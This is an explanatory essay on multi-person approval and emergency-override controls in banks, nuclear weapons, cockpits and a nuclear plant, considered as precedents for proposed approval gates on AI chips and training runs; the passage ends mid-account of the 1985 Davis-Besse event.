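# Multi-party approval and emergency access at high-risk facilities, and the case for such gates on AI hardware

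## What is a verification gate, and what do consent and emergency access mean?

A verification gate is a control that stops an action until a stated condition is met, such as an approval or a completed check. Bank vaults, nuclear weapons, machines that make DNA and the servers that hold the internet's root keys all have such gates. Researchers who study the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) have proposed similar gates for AI chip factories, the chips themselves and the largest training runs, often citing the older gates as precedents.

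Some American banks store cash that belongs to the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, in their own vaults. The Federal Reserve's *Manual of Procedures Custodial Inventory Program* (2015) requires at least two separately controlled locks on the cash, and no employee may have access to both. At least two employees must do the work while cameras record them. Both count the bundles of 1,000 notes, and each must stand where he or she can watch everything the other does. Everyone who enters must sign a log.

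This is a two-person rule, which means that no one person can perform, or be alone with, a sensitive operation. Bankers call it dual control. *Defining Internal Controls* (BankersOnline, 2006), a question-and-answer page for bank staff, gives a simple example in which one person has the key and another has the combination. Bank staff often confuse dual control with segregation of duties, where different people handle different parts of a transaction. For example, one clerk makes entries to an account and another, who cannot make entries, reconciles it. Segregation of this kind catches a bad entry after it has gone through, while dual control prevents one person from acting alone in the first place.

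The second person has to be competent as well as present. The US standards agency NIST's glossary entry *two-person control* requires each person to be "capable of detecting incorrect or unauthorized procedures", so a colleague who signs anything doesn't qualify. Duplicate keys and combinations also need dual control, since someone who finds both spares in one drawer could act alone. *Other Assets and Liabilities* (2018), a checklist from the US deposit insurer, the FDIC, has bank examiners check for this.

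The Federal Reserve sets the size of the team at between two and eight people. K-of-n approval is a rule that any k of n named approvers must agree before the gate opens, so a vault that any two of eight employees could open would have a two-of-eight gate. The real vault is stricter because the pair must be able to open two different locks. If four of the eight hold the key to one lock and the other four hold the combination to the other, only 16 of the 28 possible pairs can get in. A veto is the power of one approver to keep the gate shut by refusing or staying silent. Each member of a two-person team has a veto, but nobody in that team of eight does, because someone else with the same key or combination can step in.

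### Who is acting, who agrees, and what is allowed

A gate can check who is acting, whether others agree, or whether the action is permitted. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975; excerpted for a computer security course in Levchenko, *Principles*, 2017) distinguishes authenticating, which means verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, from authorizing, which means granting access. Consent is the agreement of other people, and it can be present when authentication or authorization is missing.

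The vault has a separate safeguard for each. A list of specimen signatures helps establish who the employees are, and requiring a partner ensures that two people agree. Other rules limit what the pair may do even when both agree. During the working day they may make only deposits and withdrawals, and they may deposit no more than four days' worth of the bank's average payments in ten- and twenty-dollar notes.

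Opening a combination lock shows that someone knows the combination, but not who that person is. A second signature shows that a colleague agreed to an action, but the action carried out may be a different one. Anyone asked to approve a large computing job would have this second problem, because they would see a description of the job before it runs, and the job itself could differ.

### Rules, interlocks and silence

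A rule works when people follow it, while an interlock is a physical or electronic device that makes the forbidden action impossible. American missile silos have used both. *Two-man rule* (Wellerstein, 2018) describes both a regulation that requires two people and a pair of launch keys set too far apart for one person to turn at the same time.

Rules fail more easily than interlocks, usually for mundane reasons. In BankersOnline's *Solving Dual Control Problems*, a bank employee reports that a time-management firm had cut branch staff and that "tremendous breaches" of the dual-control policy followed. The employee proposed keeping the combinations in sealed envelopes at a neighbouring branch, whose staff would read out the missing half over the telephone and remind the caller not to write it down. The reply called this "a particularly poor practice". After one call, a single employee may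 know both halves, and the second half then adds no protection. The distinction between rules and interlocks is therefore less clear than the definitions suggest. Two locks on a door are an interlock, but it depends on a rule that no one person may learn how to open both. Most real gates probably combine the two in this way.

Consent has two forms as well. Under active consent, an action can't go ahead until the approver says yes. Under consent by silence, it goes ahead if nobody objects within a waiting period. A bank needs the Federal Reserve's active consent, in the form of prior written agreement, before it moves a vault or materially changes its security. Before closing for a local holiday, the bank only has to give notice, which is weaker than either form of consent because the bank doesn't have to wait for a response. An approver who is asleep or unreachable can block everyone under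 active consent, while under consent by silence a wrongdoer only needs to keep the approver from noticing until the waiting period ends.

A similar problem arises when a gate's power, network or approvers are missing. A gate that then stays shut fails closed, and one that opens fails open. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that computer systems should refuse access by default. A mistake in a mechanism that grants permission tends to cause a refusal, which somebody soon notices, while a mistake in one that only lists exclusions tends to allow access, which may go unnoticed for as long as the system runs. They had design errors in mind more than power cuts, and they called refusal "a safe situation". That is usually true for stored files, but a fire exit that fails closed can kill people.

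### Emergency access

Emergency access is a planned way to open a gate without the normal approvals when waiting for them would be dangerous. With it, designers don't have to choose between leaving the gate open and keeping it shut.

The vault has a cautious procedure similar to emergency access. If the power fails, the bank must notify the Federal Reserve at once. With the Federal Reserve's approval, staff may then remove the entire stock of cash in a single withdrawal, provided they follow the usual controls and document what they did. Strictly speaking, this is a fallback for broken equipment, because staff still need all the usual approvals as well as the Federal Reserve's.

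Hospitals go much further and let a clinician open a restricted patient record without a second approver. This is called "break-glass" access, and computing has adopted it too. The American Medical Association describes a procedure in which the clinician enters additional authentication and a specific reason, and a designated staff member tracks every such access. US federal health-privacy rules require an emergency access procedure as part of access control, according to the University at Buffalo's *Emergency Access Procedure Policy (UBIT HIPAA)*.

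Break-glass access lets people act without prior consent and holds them accountable afterwards. That suits a setting where the person who broke the glass will still be on the staff next week and the likely harm is a nosy look at a colleague's file. It would work badly where the harm is irreversible. Even these light steps take up clinicians' time, so the American Medical Association, in *Are “Break-the-Glass” functions required for employee EHR access?* (an EHR is an electronic health record), advises health systems to stop applying them to every employee's records and keep them for people who have asked for the restriction.

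Exceptional access is a built-in way for a government to get into a system that is otherwise closed to it, usually encrypted communications. It is different from emergency access, despite the similar name.

### The dangers a gate reduces and the ones it adds

Designers of gates worry about honest error, theft by outsiders, and insiders (people with legitimate access) who misuse that access maliciously or because others deceive or coerce them. Saltzer and Schroeder addressed most of these threats when they wrote that, once two keys are in separate hands, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to compromise what the keys protect. Their examples were safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Bank security procedures* (2023) focuses mainly on outsiders and requires banks to adopt procedures that discourage robbery, burglary and larceny.

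A second approver helps more against some of these dangers than others. It helps considerably against error if the second person checks independently, which is why both vault employees count the money. A malicious insider has to find an accomplice, and the first colleague he approaches may report him. Deception is harder to stop this way, since a forged order that fools one approver may well fool another who sees the same forgery. A second approver adds little protection against a gunman who finds both employees in the same room, and putting them in different buildings would help more.

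Every gate also creates two new dangers. One is wrongful refusal, where an approver blocks something that ought to go ahead, out of excessive caution or self-interest. The other is delay, which can happen without any bad motive. The consequences are minor in a bank, where a customer waits, but could be serious in AI, as Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Shared control over large training runs would make it harder for a lone actor to do great harm, but could also give enormous power to every party that holds a veto.

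### AI chips, data centres and training runs

An AI chip is a processor built for the large parallel calculations that train and run AI models. The factories that make computer chips are called fabs, and only a few of them can make the most advanced chips. A few companies also dominate chip design and the production of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Sastry and colleagues estimated that, in 2022, high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 1% of all high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips. The share has presumably risen since, but a gate on AI chips would still leave nearly every other chip unaffected.

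Companies install AI chips by the thousand in data centres, which supply power and cooling, and link them so they can work on a single job. One such job is a training run, which produces a model. The chips process vast amounts of text, images or other data and adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well.

Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took 2 × 10^25 operations. The H100, an Nvidia chip of that period, can perform at most 990 trillion operations a second, and they assume it achieves 30% of that in practice. At that rate, one chip would have needed more than 2,000 years to train GPT-4, and ten thousand would have needed about eleven weeks. GPT-4 is an old model by now, so these figures give only an order of magnitude, but they show why a training run ties up thousands of chips for weeks or months.

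Training an AI model produces a file. Running a copy of the model takes far less hardware than training it, and copying the file takes almost none.

### What a precedent has to share with AI

Sastry and colleagues call shared control of training runs speculative, and they cite permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear weapons, as a precedent. Such borrowing is common because people who propose gates for AI have little experience with them, while other fields have decades of it. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. They usually justify the comparison by the scale of the possible harm and by the fact that both technologies have peaceful and military uses. Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where the two fields differ considerably, because it provides concepts and lessons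 from past failures and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. That seems right, though none of those uses is evidence that a particular gate would work. Convenience also plays a part. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) concedes that no analogy is perfect, but concentrates on the nuclear one partly because people in AI already share intuitions about deterrence.

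Whether an analogy counts as evidence depends on its structure, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes. The argument is that a source resembles a target in certain known respects and has some further feature, so the target plausibly has that feature too, despite the known differences. The conclusion never follows with certainty, and the support can be very weak. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might be inhabited because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun, turn on an axis and in some cases have moons. Most of these similarities don't determine whether a planet can support life.

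An argument from nuclear locks to AI chips can go wrong in the same way. The feature to carry over is that the gate prevents harm at a bearable cost, so the similarities that matter are those that allowed the older gates to do this. That nuclear weapons and AI are both powerful and dangerous says very little about whether a lock would hold. Five conditions bear on it more directly:

1. A scarce object. Somebody has to be able to count the things behind the gate and put a lock on each. Chips meet this condition better than models do. Sastry and colleagues compare chips to uranium, since both are hard to produce and potentially open to monitoring, while granting that a chip is closer to the centrifuge that enriches uranium than to the uranium. A model's weights can spread as cheaply as any other file.

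2. Few operators. A bank can vet and train eight people, and it will notice if one of them stops turning up.

3. Rare use. Each opening uses up some of the approvers' attention, and the hundredth request of the day is likely to get less of it than the first.

4. Grave harm. Paying two people to do one person's job is a waste unless the possible loss is large. This condition differs from the other four, because it supplies a reason to want a gate and has no bearing on whether the gate can work.

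5. Time to decide. Approvers need long enough to check a request before the opportunity, or the danger, has passed. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) treats speed as the main break in the nuclear comparison: AI spreads so fast, and has such low barriers to entry, that its governance must work at "software speed", and treaties may be too slow. That is more persuasive for finished models than for training. A run that lasts eleven weeks, and that somebody had to plan for well before it began, leaves approvers a fair amount of time. Once anyone can download the model, they have almost none.

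## Why do nuclear weapons need more than one person's approval?

An American nuclear weapon must always detonate when the president orders it to, and never at any other time. Insiders call this the "always/never rule", according to *Nuclear Surety*, a US Department of Defense handbook chapter on the safety and control of the arsenal. The two demands conflict because every extra lock or signature makes an unauthorised explosion less likely but could also block or delay a genuine order. Most arguments about nuclear gates have been about how much of one risk to accept in order to reduce the other.

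### Two people and two keys

The two-person rule applies whenever anyone has authorised access to an American nuclear weapon. Both people must have passed a screening that includes a security investigation, a medical evaluation and an interview. The Department of Defense's *DoD General Nuclear Weapon System Safety Rules* (1996) let people depart from most safety rules in an emergency. Even then, nobody may hand an American weapon to an ally's forces, or fire one, without a valid order.

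The Air Force added an interlock for missiles. The United States has kept Minuteman intercontinental missiles in underground silos since 1962, and two officers in an underground control centre oversee them. When a coded order arrives, the officers check that it is authentic and take two keys from a safe. They must turn the keys in unison, in switches that the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* puts 12 feet apart. The missiles launch only after a second "vote" arrives from another control centre or an airborne command post.

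*All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) explains that five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 missiles, and that votes from any two crews will launch them. This is a two-of-five gate in which each vote needs both members of a crew. Four willing officers are enough, and Knight-Boyle points out that six refusals wouldn't stop them, which is true if the six make up three whole crews. Four refusals could be enough if they came from four different crews, because only one crew could then vote, although an airborne command post might still supply the second vote. The threshold is presumably low so that the missiles can still be launched after an enemy attack has destroyed some of the control centres, but this also means that three crews can't prevent a launch by refusing.

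The Soviet Union relied more on people. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges near the Soviet submarine B-59. Its captain thought war had begun and wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo. According to *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter in a security engineering textbook, he needed the agreement of two other officers, and one of them, Vasily Arkhipov, prevented the launch by refusing.

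The same chapter describes a case in which several checkers failed. In 2007 airmen in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six cruise missiles with live warheads onto a bomber, which flew them to Louisiana. The handlers used an out-of-date schedule. The ground crew didn't wait for the inspection to finish or look through the glass portholes that would have shown them the warheads. The control centre didn't check the identification numbers, and the navigator didn't look at the wing that held the live missiles. These checkers weren't independent, because each relied on the others. Five independent checkers who each missed one error in ten would together miss only one error in 100,000.

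### American weapons on allied runways

Permissive action links (PALs), the coded locks on nuclear weapons, grew out of worry about allies. In the 1950s the United States stationed nuclear weapons in Western Europe to deter a Soviet invasion and assigned many of them to allied forces. The West German and Italian governments didn't object or ask when or how anyone might use the weapons, according to the National Security Archive's *The U.S. Nuclear Presence in Western Europe, 1954-1962, Part I*.

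American control of nuclear weapons abroad could be very weak. *Nuclear Command and Control* reproduces an account of a visit to bases in Germany and Turkey, where the visitors saw aircraft loaded with fully operational nuclear weapons and foreign pilots in the cockpits. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When asked what he would do if a pilot decided to take off, the sentry at the German base said he would shoot the pilot, and Harold Agnew, a weapons physicist among the visitors, told him to shoot the bomb.

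In July 1961 Marvin Stern, a Defense Department research official, proposed mechanical and electronic interlocks for nuclear weapons. John Pender of the State Department objected that a lock couldn't stop an ally from seizing a weapon, but granted that it would probably remove the main reason to do so. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US military officers, concluded that no change was necessary. After reading their paper, Pender had an uneasy feeling that units in the field would use their weapons "when and how they see fit", without waiting for the president. These exchanges come from the National Security Archive's notes on declassified papers, which OpEdNews reprinted.

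### What Kennedy bought in 1962

President Kennedy settled the matter on 6 June 1962 with National Security Action Memorandum 160 (NSAM-160). The memorandum came four months before the Cuban missile crisis, although *Nuclear Command and Control* presents it as a response to that crisis. The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) contains the memorandum and an attached note by Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser.

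Wiesner listed four things that a lock might achieve, in order of technical difficulty:

1. Stop a single psychotic individual.
2. Meet the legal and political requirements of American control.
3. Prevent unauthorised use by American or allied forces in a crisis or in combat.
4. Make a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that seized it by force.

He thought existing measures already achieved part of the first aim. Engineers could not achieve the last aim until they could make a weapon destroy itself when someone tried to bypass the lock.

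He then set out five programmes, with estimates from the Atomic Energy Commission, which built the weapons. Sums are in millions of 1962 dollars.

| Alternative | Weapons to receive locks | Completion | Total cost | Cost in fiscal year 1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy, and bombs for allied aircraft on quick-reaction alert | June 1963 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| II | All weapons assigned to allied forces, except those for British delivery systems based in Britain | October 1963 | 8.1 | 7.8 |
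| III | All weapons assigned to allied forces | December 1963 | 10.2 | 8.7 |
| IV | As III, plus American forces' weapons in NATO, except those on American delivery systems in Britain | March 1964 | 15.2 | 10.7 |
| V | As IV, plus the excepted weapons in Britain and those for attack aircraft on carriers in European waters | August 1964 | 23.4 | 10.7 |

Kennedy chose Alternative V, the widest and most expensive. Alternative III would have locked every weapon in allied hands for $10.2 million, but he accepted more than double the cost and eight months' delay to put locks on American forces' weapons too. That choice is better evidence of concern about misuse by Americans than the order of Wiesner's list of worries. *Nuclear Command and Control* says that the government sold the policy to Congress as protection against foreigners, while a deranged American officer was really Wiesner's top worry.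 This misreads the list, because the first item is the easiest problem to solve.

The locks were cheap. *Nuclear Command and Control* counts 7,000 American weapons in NATO commands at the time, which would put the price at about $3,300 per lock. Even if there were half as many weapons, each lock would have cost less than $7,000. Neither figure includes the cost of the people and communications needed to manage the codes.

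Kennedy got fairly crude equipment for $23.4 million. Bombs and longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock that needed a preset number. Some bombs were hard to modify, so a mechanical combination lock would cover the socket for their arming plug until something better was ready. The plugs for these bombs, and for short-range missiles and artillery shells, would go in safes that could destroy their contents. Wiesner had no solution for the Davy Crockett, a nuclear weapon too small to have much room for a lock.

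Wiesner also pointed out that any level of command could hold the number. If the American officer guarding a weapon had it, the weapon would be as ready to fire as it would be without the lock. He intended this to reassure the armed services, but it also means a lock protects a weapon only from people who don't have the number.

### How a PAL works, as far as anyone outside knows

According to the Department of Defense, a permissive action link (PAL) can be inside a weapon or attached to it, and can block launching as well as arming. Most modern American PALs accept several codes. Some weapons also have a disablement system, which lets their custodians make a warhead inoperable without an explosion. Others have an active protection system that detects tampering and automatically destroys critical parts. Many weapons lack one or both of these systems.

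More detail comes from Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, who worked from open sources and had no security clearance. Recent codes have 6 or 12 digits, and different codes can arm different groups of weapons, test the lock or change the code. Too many wrong entries disable the weapon permanently. This limit is what makes a short code safe. Somebody with unlimited tries would eventually find any six-digit number, but with ten tries the chance of success is one in 100,000. (The real limit isn't public.)

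Accounts of how the lock acts on the weapon are inferences. Bellovin thinks it probably interrupts the high-voltage supply to the detonators, at first with rotors like those in old cipher machines and later controlled by a microprocessor. *Nuclear Command and Control* instead describes a lock buried in the plutonium core. Both accounts could be right about different generations.

Bellovin concludes that people could bypass the early permissive action links (PALs) with difficulty, but apparently can't bypass the newest. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) says only that coded devices "delay" deliberate unauthorised acts.

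Separate components keep stray electricity away from a weapon's detonators, so preventing accidents is not the PAL's main purpose. The design standard allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of premature detonation over a weapon's life in normal conditions. A PAL opens for anyone who has the code. Any need for several people to agree comes from the way the military distributes codes and from the two-person rule. When AI researchers cite PALs as a precedent for shared control, the actual precedent is therefore the whole command system around them.

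### Resistance, delay and eight zeros

According to Bellovin, officers resented the idea that anyone needed to guard against them, and they feared that locks would make the weapons less reliable. The generals accepted the locks when they saw that they could put locked weapons closer to the front, because Soviet troops who captured one couldn't use it. So the locks also encouraged the military to expose its weapons more, which must have offset some of the protection the locks gave.

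The permissive action link (PAL) programme had the highest national priority by March 1963, according to The President and the Bomb's *Document Library*, but it ran years behind Wiesner's schedule. Bellovin reports that some American weapons in Greece or Turkey still had no PALs in 1974. In 1981 half of all PALs were still mechanical combination locks, which Wiesner had recommended only as a stopgap. Some missile submarines had no comparable control until 1997.

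NSAM-160 didn't cover the Minuteman missiles, which were in the United States. In August 1963, a Defense Department memorandum (catalogued by Rizzuto in *Permissive link for Minuteman*) put off a decision on fitting them with locks until a feasibility report was ready. What happened next is still disputed.

Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, wrote in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004) that the missiles had locks but everyone knew the combination. He said that the Strategic Air Command, which ran the missile force, had set the code to eight zeros because it worried more about a lock blocking a real launch order than about an unauthorised launch. The crews' checklist required them to check that the code was still all zeros. Robert McNamara, who believed he had personally ensured that the locks were in place when he was defence secretary, told Blair that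 he was "absolutely shocked and outraged".

After the story about a launch code of eight zeros spread in 2013, the House Armed Services Committee asked the Pentagon whether it was true. The Pentagon replied that such a code "has never been used to enable a MM ICBM" (a Minuteman missile), according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014), which cites *Foreign Policy*. The reply also said, as quoted by the popular history site Commonplace Facts (2020), that a crew must first unlock the missile and two control centres must then command the launch, using codes that the centres don't store.

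Blair (2015) answered with the Air Force's own manuals. The 1973 edition says that the code switches will be at 00000000 "under normal conditions". The Air Force could argue that this wording doesn't cover a launch, but the firing checklist has the crew turn the enable switch and contains no step for entering a code. The 1978 edition adds that step. The Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977 is stronger evidence because it describes a plan to end each control centre's independent launch ability by "removing the launch enable code" from the centre.

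A code kept next to the switch doesn't stop the people in the room from launching, whatever its digits are. The Air Force's description of codes from outside fits the system after 1977, and its denial may depend on a narrow definition of a code. Blair seems to be right on the main point, that the lock didn't stop a crew from launching without higher authority. The two keys and the second vote were still in place, so a lone officer couldn't have launched anything, but four officers in two control centres apparently could have.

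To save money, the command wanted fewer crews, which meant more frequent shifts, so it decided to let one officer sleep on duty. (Blair says that crews had been doing this all along, against the two-person rule.) The command needed a technical safeguard to make up for the sleeping officer, so in 1977 it began requiring a real code from outside. Such a code also needs upkeep. Alston (2011), then commander of the missile force, wrote in *A Report from the Alert Force* that the yearly change of launch codes was the force's most challenging peacetime operation.

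### Two governments and one weapon

Dual-key weapons, which need action by two governments, are the closest nuclear precedent for requiring consent between states. Under the Department of Defense's 1996 manual, an allied unit supplies the aircraft or other delivery system, and an American custodial unit keeps the weapons. NATO commanders send the mission order to the allied unit, while American commanders send the custodial unit its orders to transfer and release the weapons. The custodial unit hands over a weapon only when valid orders have come through both channels.

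Each side has a veto because it controls something the other needs. The United States can withhold the weapon, and the ally can presumably ground its aircraft. PALs strengthened only the American veto, because an ally could no longer get a working bomb just by overpowering the guards. It would also need a code that only the Americans could release.

The ally's veto doesn't extend to the rest of the American arsenal. Knight-Boyle finds that presidents since Truman have made various agreements to consult allies but have refused any that would limit their freedom to use nuclear weapons. An ally that keeps its own aircraft on the ground can't stop an American crew from flying the same mission. The precedent therefore supports the modest conclusion that two states can share control of an object when each already holds an essential part of it, but it offers little support for the idea that a powerful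 state will let another veto its use of equipment it fully owns and controls.

### The person a PAL doesn't stop

A PAL keeps people who don't have the code from using a weapon, but it doesn't restrain the president, who can order a nuclear strike without anyone's approval, even if every adviser objects. According to Knight-Boyle, the president reads out a code from a card to prove his identity, and a command centre turns his order into a message of about 150 characters, which includes the codes that unlock the weapons. Launch crews check that the message is genuine, but they can't judge whether the order is lawful because they know almost nothing about why the president gave it.

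Senior officers at the command centre could question the order, and the law obliges them to refuse an illegal one, but no technical lock enforces that duty. In 1974 James Schlesinger, the defence secretary, was so worried about President Nixon's behaviour that he told military officials to check with him or the secretary of state before carrying out a nuclear order from Nixon, but they had no obligation to do so.

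Several proposals would give someone other than the president a formal say in a nuclear launch. One bill would require Congress to approve a first strike. The security scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman would have the defence secretary certify that an order is valid and the attorney general certify that it is legal, except under enemy attack. Knight-Boyle objects that giving unelected officials a veto may be unconstitutional and that a president's own appointee would be a poor check. Officials might also argue about whether an attack had begun, and a second approver might be dead or unreachable when missiles were on their way.

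The last objection is strong when missiles are in the air, since the president may then have less than ten minutes to decide. Blair (2014) quotes General Lee Butler, a former commander of the strategic forces, as saying that the system was "structured to drive the president invariably toward a decision to launch under attack". The objection is much weaker for a strike the president initiates, because there is usually time to find a second approver. Knight-Boyle concludes that sole authority may be the best arrangement as long as nuclear weapons exist. That is plausible for retaliation, but the case for sole authority over a first strike seems to rest more on constitutional law and politics than on speed.

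PALs also lose much of their value once a war starts. War on the Rocks notes that American controls focus on preventing use before the president authorises it and argues that the danger of unauthorised launch is greater after a first limited strike.

### What a clean record can show

As far as the public knows, nobody has ever detonated a nuclear weapon without authorisation. That is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a substantial yearly risk. If the chance of an unauthorised detonation had been 3.7% every year, there would still have been about a one-in-twenty chance of getting through 80 years without one.

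The record is even weaker evidence about any single safeguard, because guards, screening, key switches, codes and luck were all at work together. Some of these safeguards fail fairly often. In 2014 the Air Force found 34 missile officers cheating on their monthly exams, and 92 had lost their certification by the end of the investigations, according to NTI's *Cheating, Drugs, and the Nuclear Codes*. No launch followed, perhaps because the other safeguards were sound, or perhaps because nobody was trying to launch a missile.

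Testing gives more assurance that a launch will always work when ordered than that an unauthorized launch will never happen. The military rehearses launches, but it can't rehearse every way an insider might try to cause one. Even for ordered launches, the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* finds that the overall probability of success is unknown, because the military doesn't combine its figures for crews and for weapons.

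The Minuteman missile force offers the closest thing to a comparison of nuclear weapons with and without a lock. If Blair is right, the force had no code that could have stopped its own crews from launching without authorisation for its first 15 years, including the Cuban missile crisis, and has had one ever since. There was no unauthorised launch in either period.

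## What happens when a gate must be opened in an emergency?

Airliners, nuclear power plants and hospitals all lock things that somebody may have to reach within minutes, without the usual approval. Their emergency plans have had very different results. A co-pilot who could refuse entry to the cockpit used that power to kill everyone on board an airliner. During an emergency at a nuclear plant, the locks seem to have delayed the operators very little. In Norwegian hospitals, staff overrode the controls on patient records so often that the override became a routine way to get access.

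### The lock on a cockpit door

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, regulators required cockpit doors that could resist gunfire, grenade fragments and forced entry. Such a door also keeps rescuers out if the pilots fall unconscious, so the regulations provide for emergency access. *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (BEA, 2016), the French air accident agency's report on the loss of Germanwings flight 9525, explains how the cockpit door lock on that Airbus A320 worked.

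Someone who wants to enter types a code on a keypad in the cabin, and a buzzer sounds in the cockpit. The pilots can see the area outside the door on a video screen, and a switch between their seats lets them unlock the door or refuse. The result depends on which code the person typed:

| Code | Buzzer in the cockpit | If no pilot responds | If a pilot selects LOCK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 second | Door stays locked | Door stays locked and the keypad goes dead for 5 minutes |
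| Emergency | Up to 15 seconds | Door unlocks for 5 seconds | Door stays locked and the keypad goes dead for 5 minutes |

The cockpit door stays locked if nobody answers the normal code, but it unlocks if nobody answers the emergency code within 15 seconds, because a pilot who doesn't respond to the buzzer for that long is probably unable to. A conscious pilot can still refuse entry by selecting LOCK, since a hijacker might force the emergency code out of a flight attendant. Pilots can also select LOCK before anyone enters a code, and each new selection restarts the five-minute lock. If the system loses power, the door unlocks.

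All this assumes that whoever is conscious in the cockpit belongs there and means well, which is usually true. In March 2012, a JetBlue captain became incoherent on a flight from New York to Las Vegas and walked out of the cockpit. The first officer brought in an off-duty captain to help. When the sick captain ran back and tried to enter his code, passengers restrained him at the first officer's request. If every pilot could always open the door from outside, he might have got back to the controls.

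### Germanwings flight 9525

On 24 March 2015, flight 9525 was flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf with 150 people on board. The captain left the cockpit at 9:30:24, about three minutes after the aircraft reached cruising altitude. Twenty-nine seconds later, the co-pilot changed the autopilot's target from 38,000 feet to 100 feet, the lowest setting available. The descent took just over ten minutes.

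The buzzer sounded for one second at 9:34:31. The recorders then picked up four calls on the cabin interphone, repeated knocking, a muffled voice asking for the door to be opened and, near the end, five violent blows. The co-pilot answered none of this and ignored fourteen radio calls from civil and military controllers. The recorder captured his breathing until seconds before the aircraft hit a mountainside at 9:41:06.

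A one-second buzz signals a normal request, and the BEA's timeline has no 15-second emergency tone. The captain may still have tried the emergency code. Once the co-pilot had selected LOCK, the keypad would have ignored any code for five minutes and the buzzer would have stayed silent. The BEA concluded that the co-pilot kept the door locked on purpose. If he had selected LOCK only once, just after the buzz, the lockout would have ended about 95 seconds before the impact, leaving enough time for the emergency code to work, so he may have selected it more than once.

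He had apparently rehearsed on the outbound flight that morning. While alone in the cockpit, he set the target altitude to 100 feet several times and then changed it back. The aircraft was already descending on a controller's instructions, so its path did not reveal what he was doing. French radar received the altitude he had selected, but the controllers' screens did not yet display it.

The same danger had arisen in November 2013 on a LAM airliner over Namibia. The co-pilot had gone to the toilet, leaving the captain alone in the cockpit, when the autopilot was set three times to take the aircraft down to the ground. The recorder picked up knocking and calls from people trying to get in before the crash, which killed 33 people. According to the BEA, the regulators who had strengthened cockpit doors assumed that the threat would come from outside and never fully considered one from inside.

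Medical standards accept roughly a 1% annual chance that a pilot will become incapacitated, because the other pilot can usually take over. The BEA argued that the limit should be at least a hundred times lower for mental disorders that might lead a pilot to crash on purpose, because the other pilot may be outside the cockpit door or may lose a struggle for the controls. It conceded that examiners might not be able to meet this target, since a pilot can hide an illness.

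### Why the two-person cockpit rule came and went

Three days after the crash, the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) recommended that airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times, or take equivalent precautions. In practice, a flight attendant would come in whenever a pilot left. The attendant could open the door in an emergency, and the BEA thought another person's mere presence might interrupt a suicidal pilot's thoughts.

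The recommendation resembles the two-person rule for nuclear weapons, but that rule requires both missile officers to act, whereas either person in the cockpit can unlock the door. The pilot therefore can't keep the door locked alone, as the Germanwings co-pilot did, but the attendant can let an attacker in.

It is also uncertain how much protection the second person provides. In 1994 a Royal Air Maroc captain flew his aircraft into the ground, killing 44 people, and the co-pilot beside him could not stop him. A Japan Airlines captain did much the same in 1982, pushing the control column forward with both hands while the co-pilot pulled it back. A flight attendant with no flying experience would presumably do worse than either co-pilot, but could let the other pilot back into the cockpit. The BEA judged that the rule would make suicide more difficult but would not prevent it.

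Officials favoured the rule at first. An EASA task force noted in July 2015 that airlines in many countries had already followed the practice, and it knew of no incident caused by a flight attendant in the cockpit. It recommended keeping the rule and evaluating it after a year. A German task force agreed that the rule increased safety, but the unions for pilots and flight attendants thought it could be dropped. Some airlines evidently took the new risk seriously, because they gave attendants extra security screening and kept temporary staff out of the role.

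EASA relaxed its advice in 2016 and let each airline decide based on its own risk assessment, including how well it screened its pilots and looked after their mental health. Lufthansa and its sister airlines, including Germanwings, dropped the two-person cockpit rule in 2017. A common argument against the rule was that swapping people in and out kept the door open more often and for longer, which gave an attacker more chances. The rule added a small risk on nearly every flight to reduce a grave risk on very few, and nobody could measure either risk well. Such incidents are so rare that a few years without one is weak evidence for either side.

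The BEA considered changing the door so that a pilot who left the cockpit could get back in with a key, or with a fingerprint reader that the person inside couldn't override. Airlines could also move the armoured door back to put a toilet on the pilots' side, which would leave passengers with one fewer. The BEA observed that "a door cannot address a risk that could be present from both sides". It recommended none of these changes, because it thought that they would weaken security or add cost for little gain, and that an attack from the cabin remained the greater danger.

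### What the locks cost at Davis-Besse

Locks can also obstruct people with good intentions. Early on 9 June 1985, the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio lost all the water supply to its steam generators. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, and the steam generators normally carry that heat away. Investigators from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reconstructed the night's events in *Loss of Main and Auxiliary Feedwater Event at the Davis-Besse Plant* (1985).

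At 1:35 a.m. one of the two main pumps failed, and the reactor shut down automatically half a minute later. Valves in the steam lines then closed unnecessarily and cut off steam to the other main pump. An operator tried to start the emergency supply but pressed the wrong two buttons, which shut the emergency valves instead. The shift supervisor corrected the mistake within about a minute, but by then both emergency pumps had tripped, and the valves would not reopen. By 1:44 the staff had tried everything possible from the control room, and somebody had to go to the equipment.

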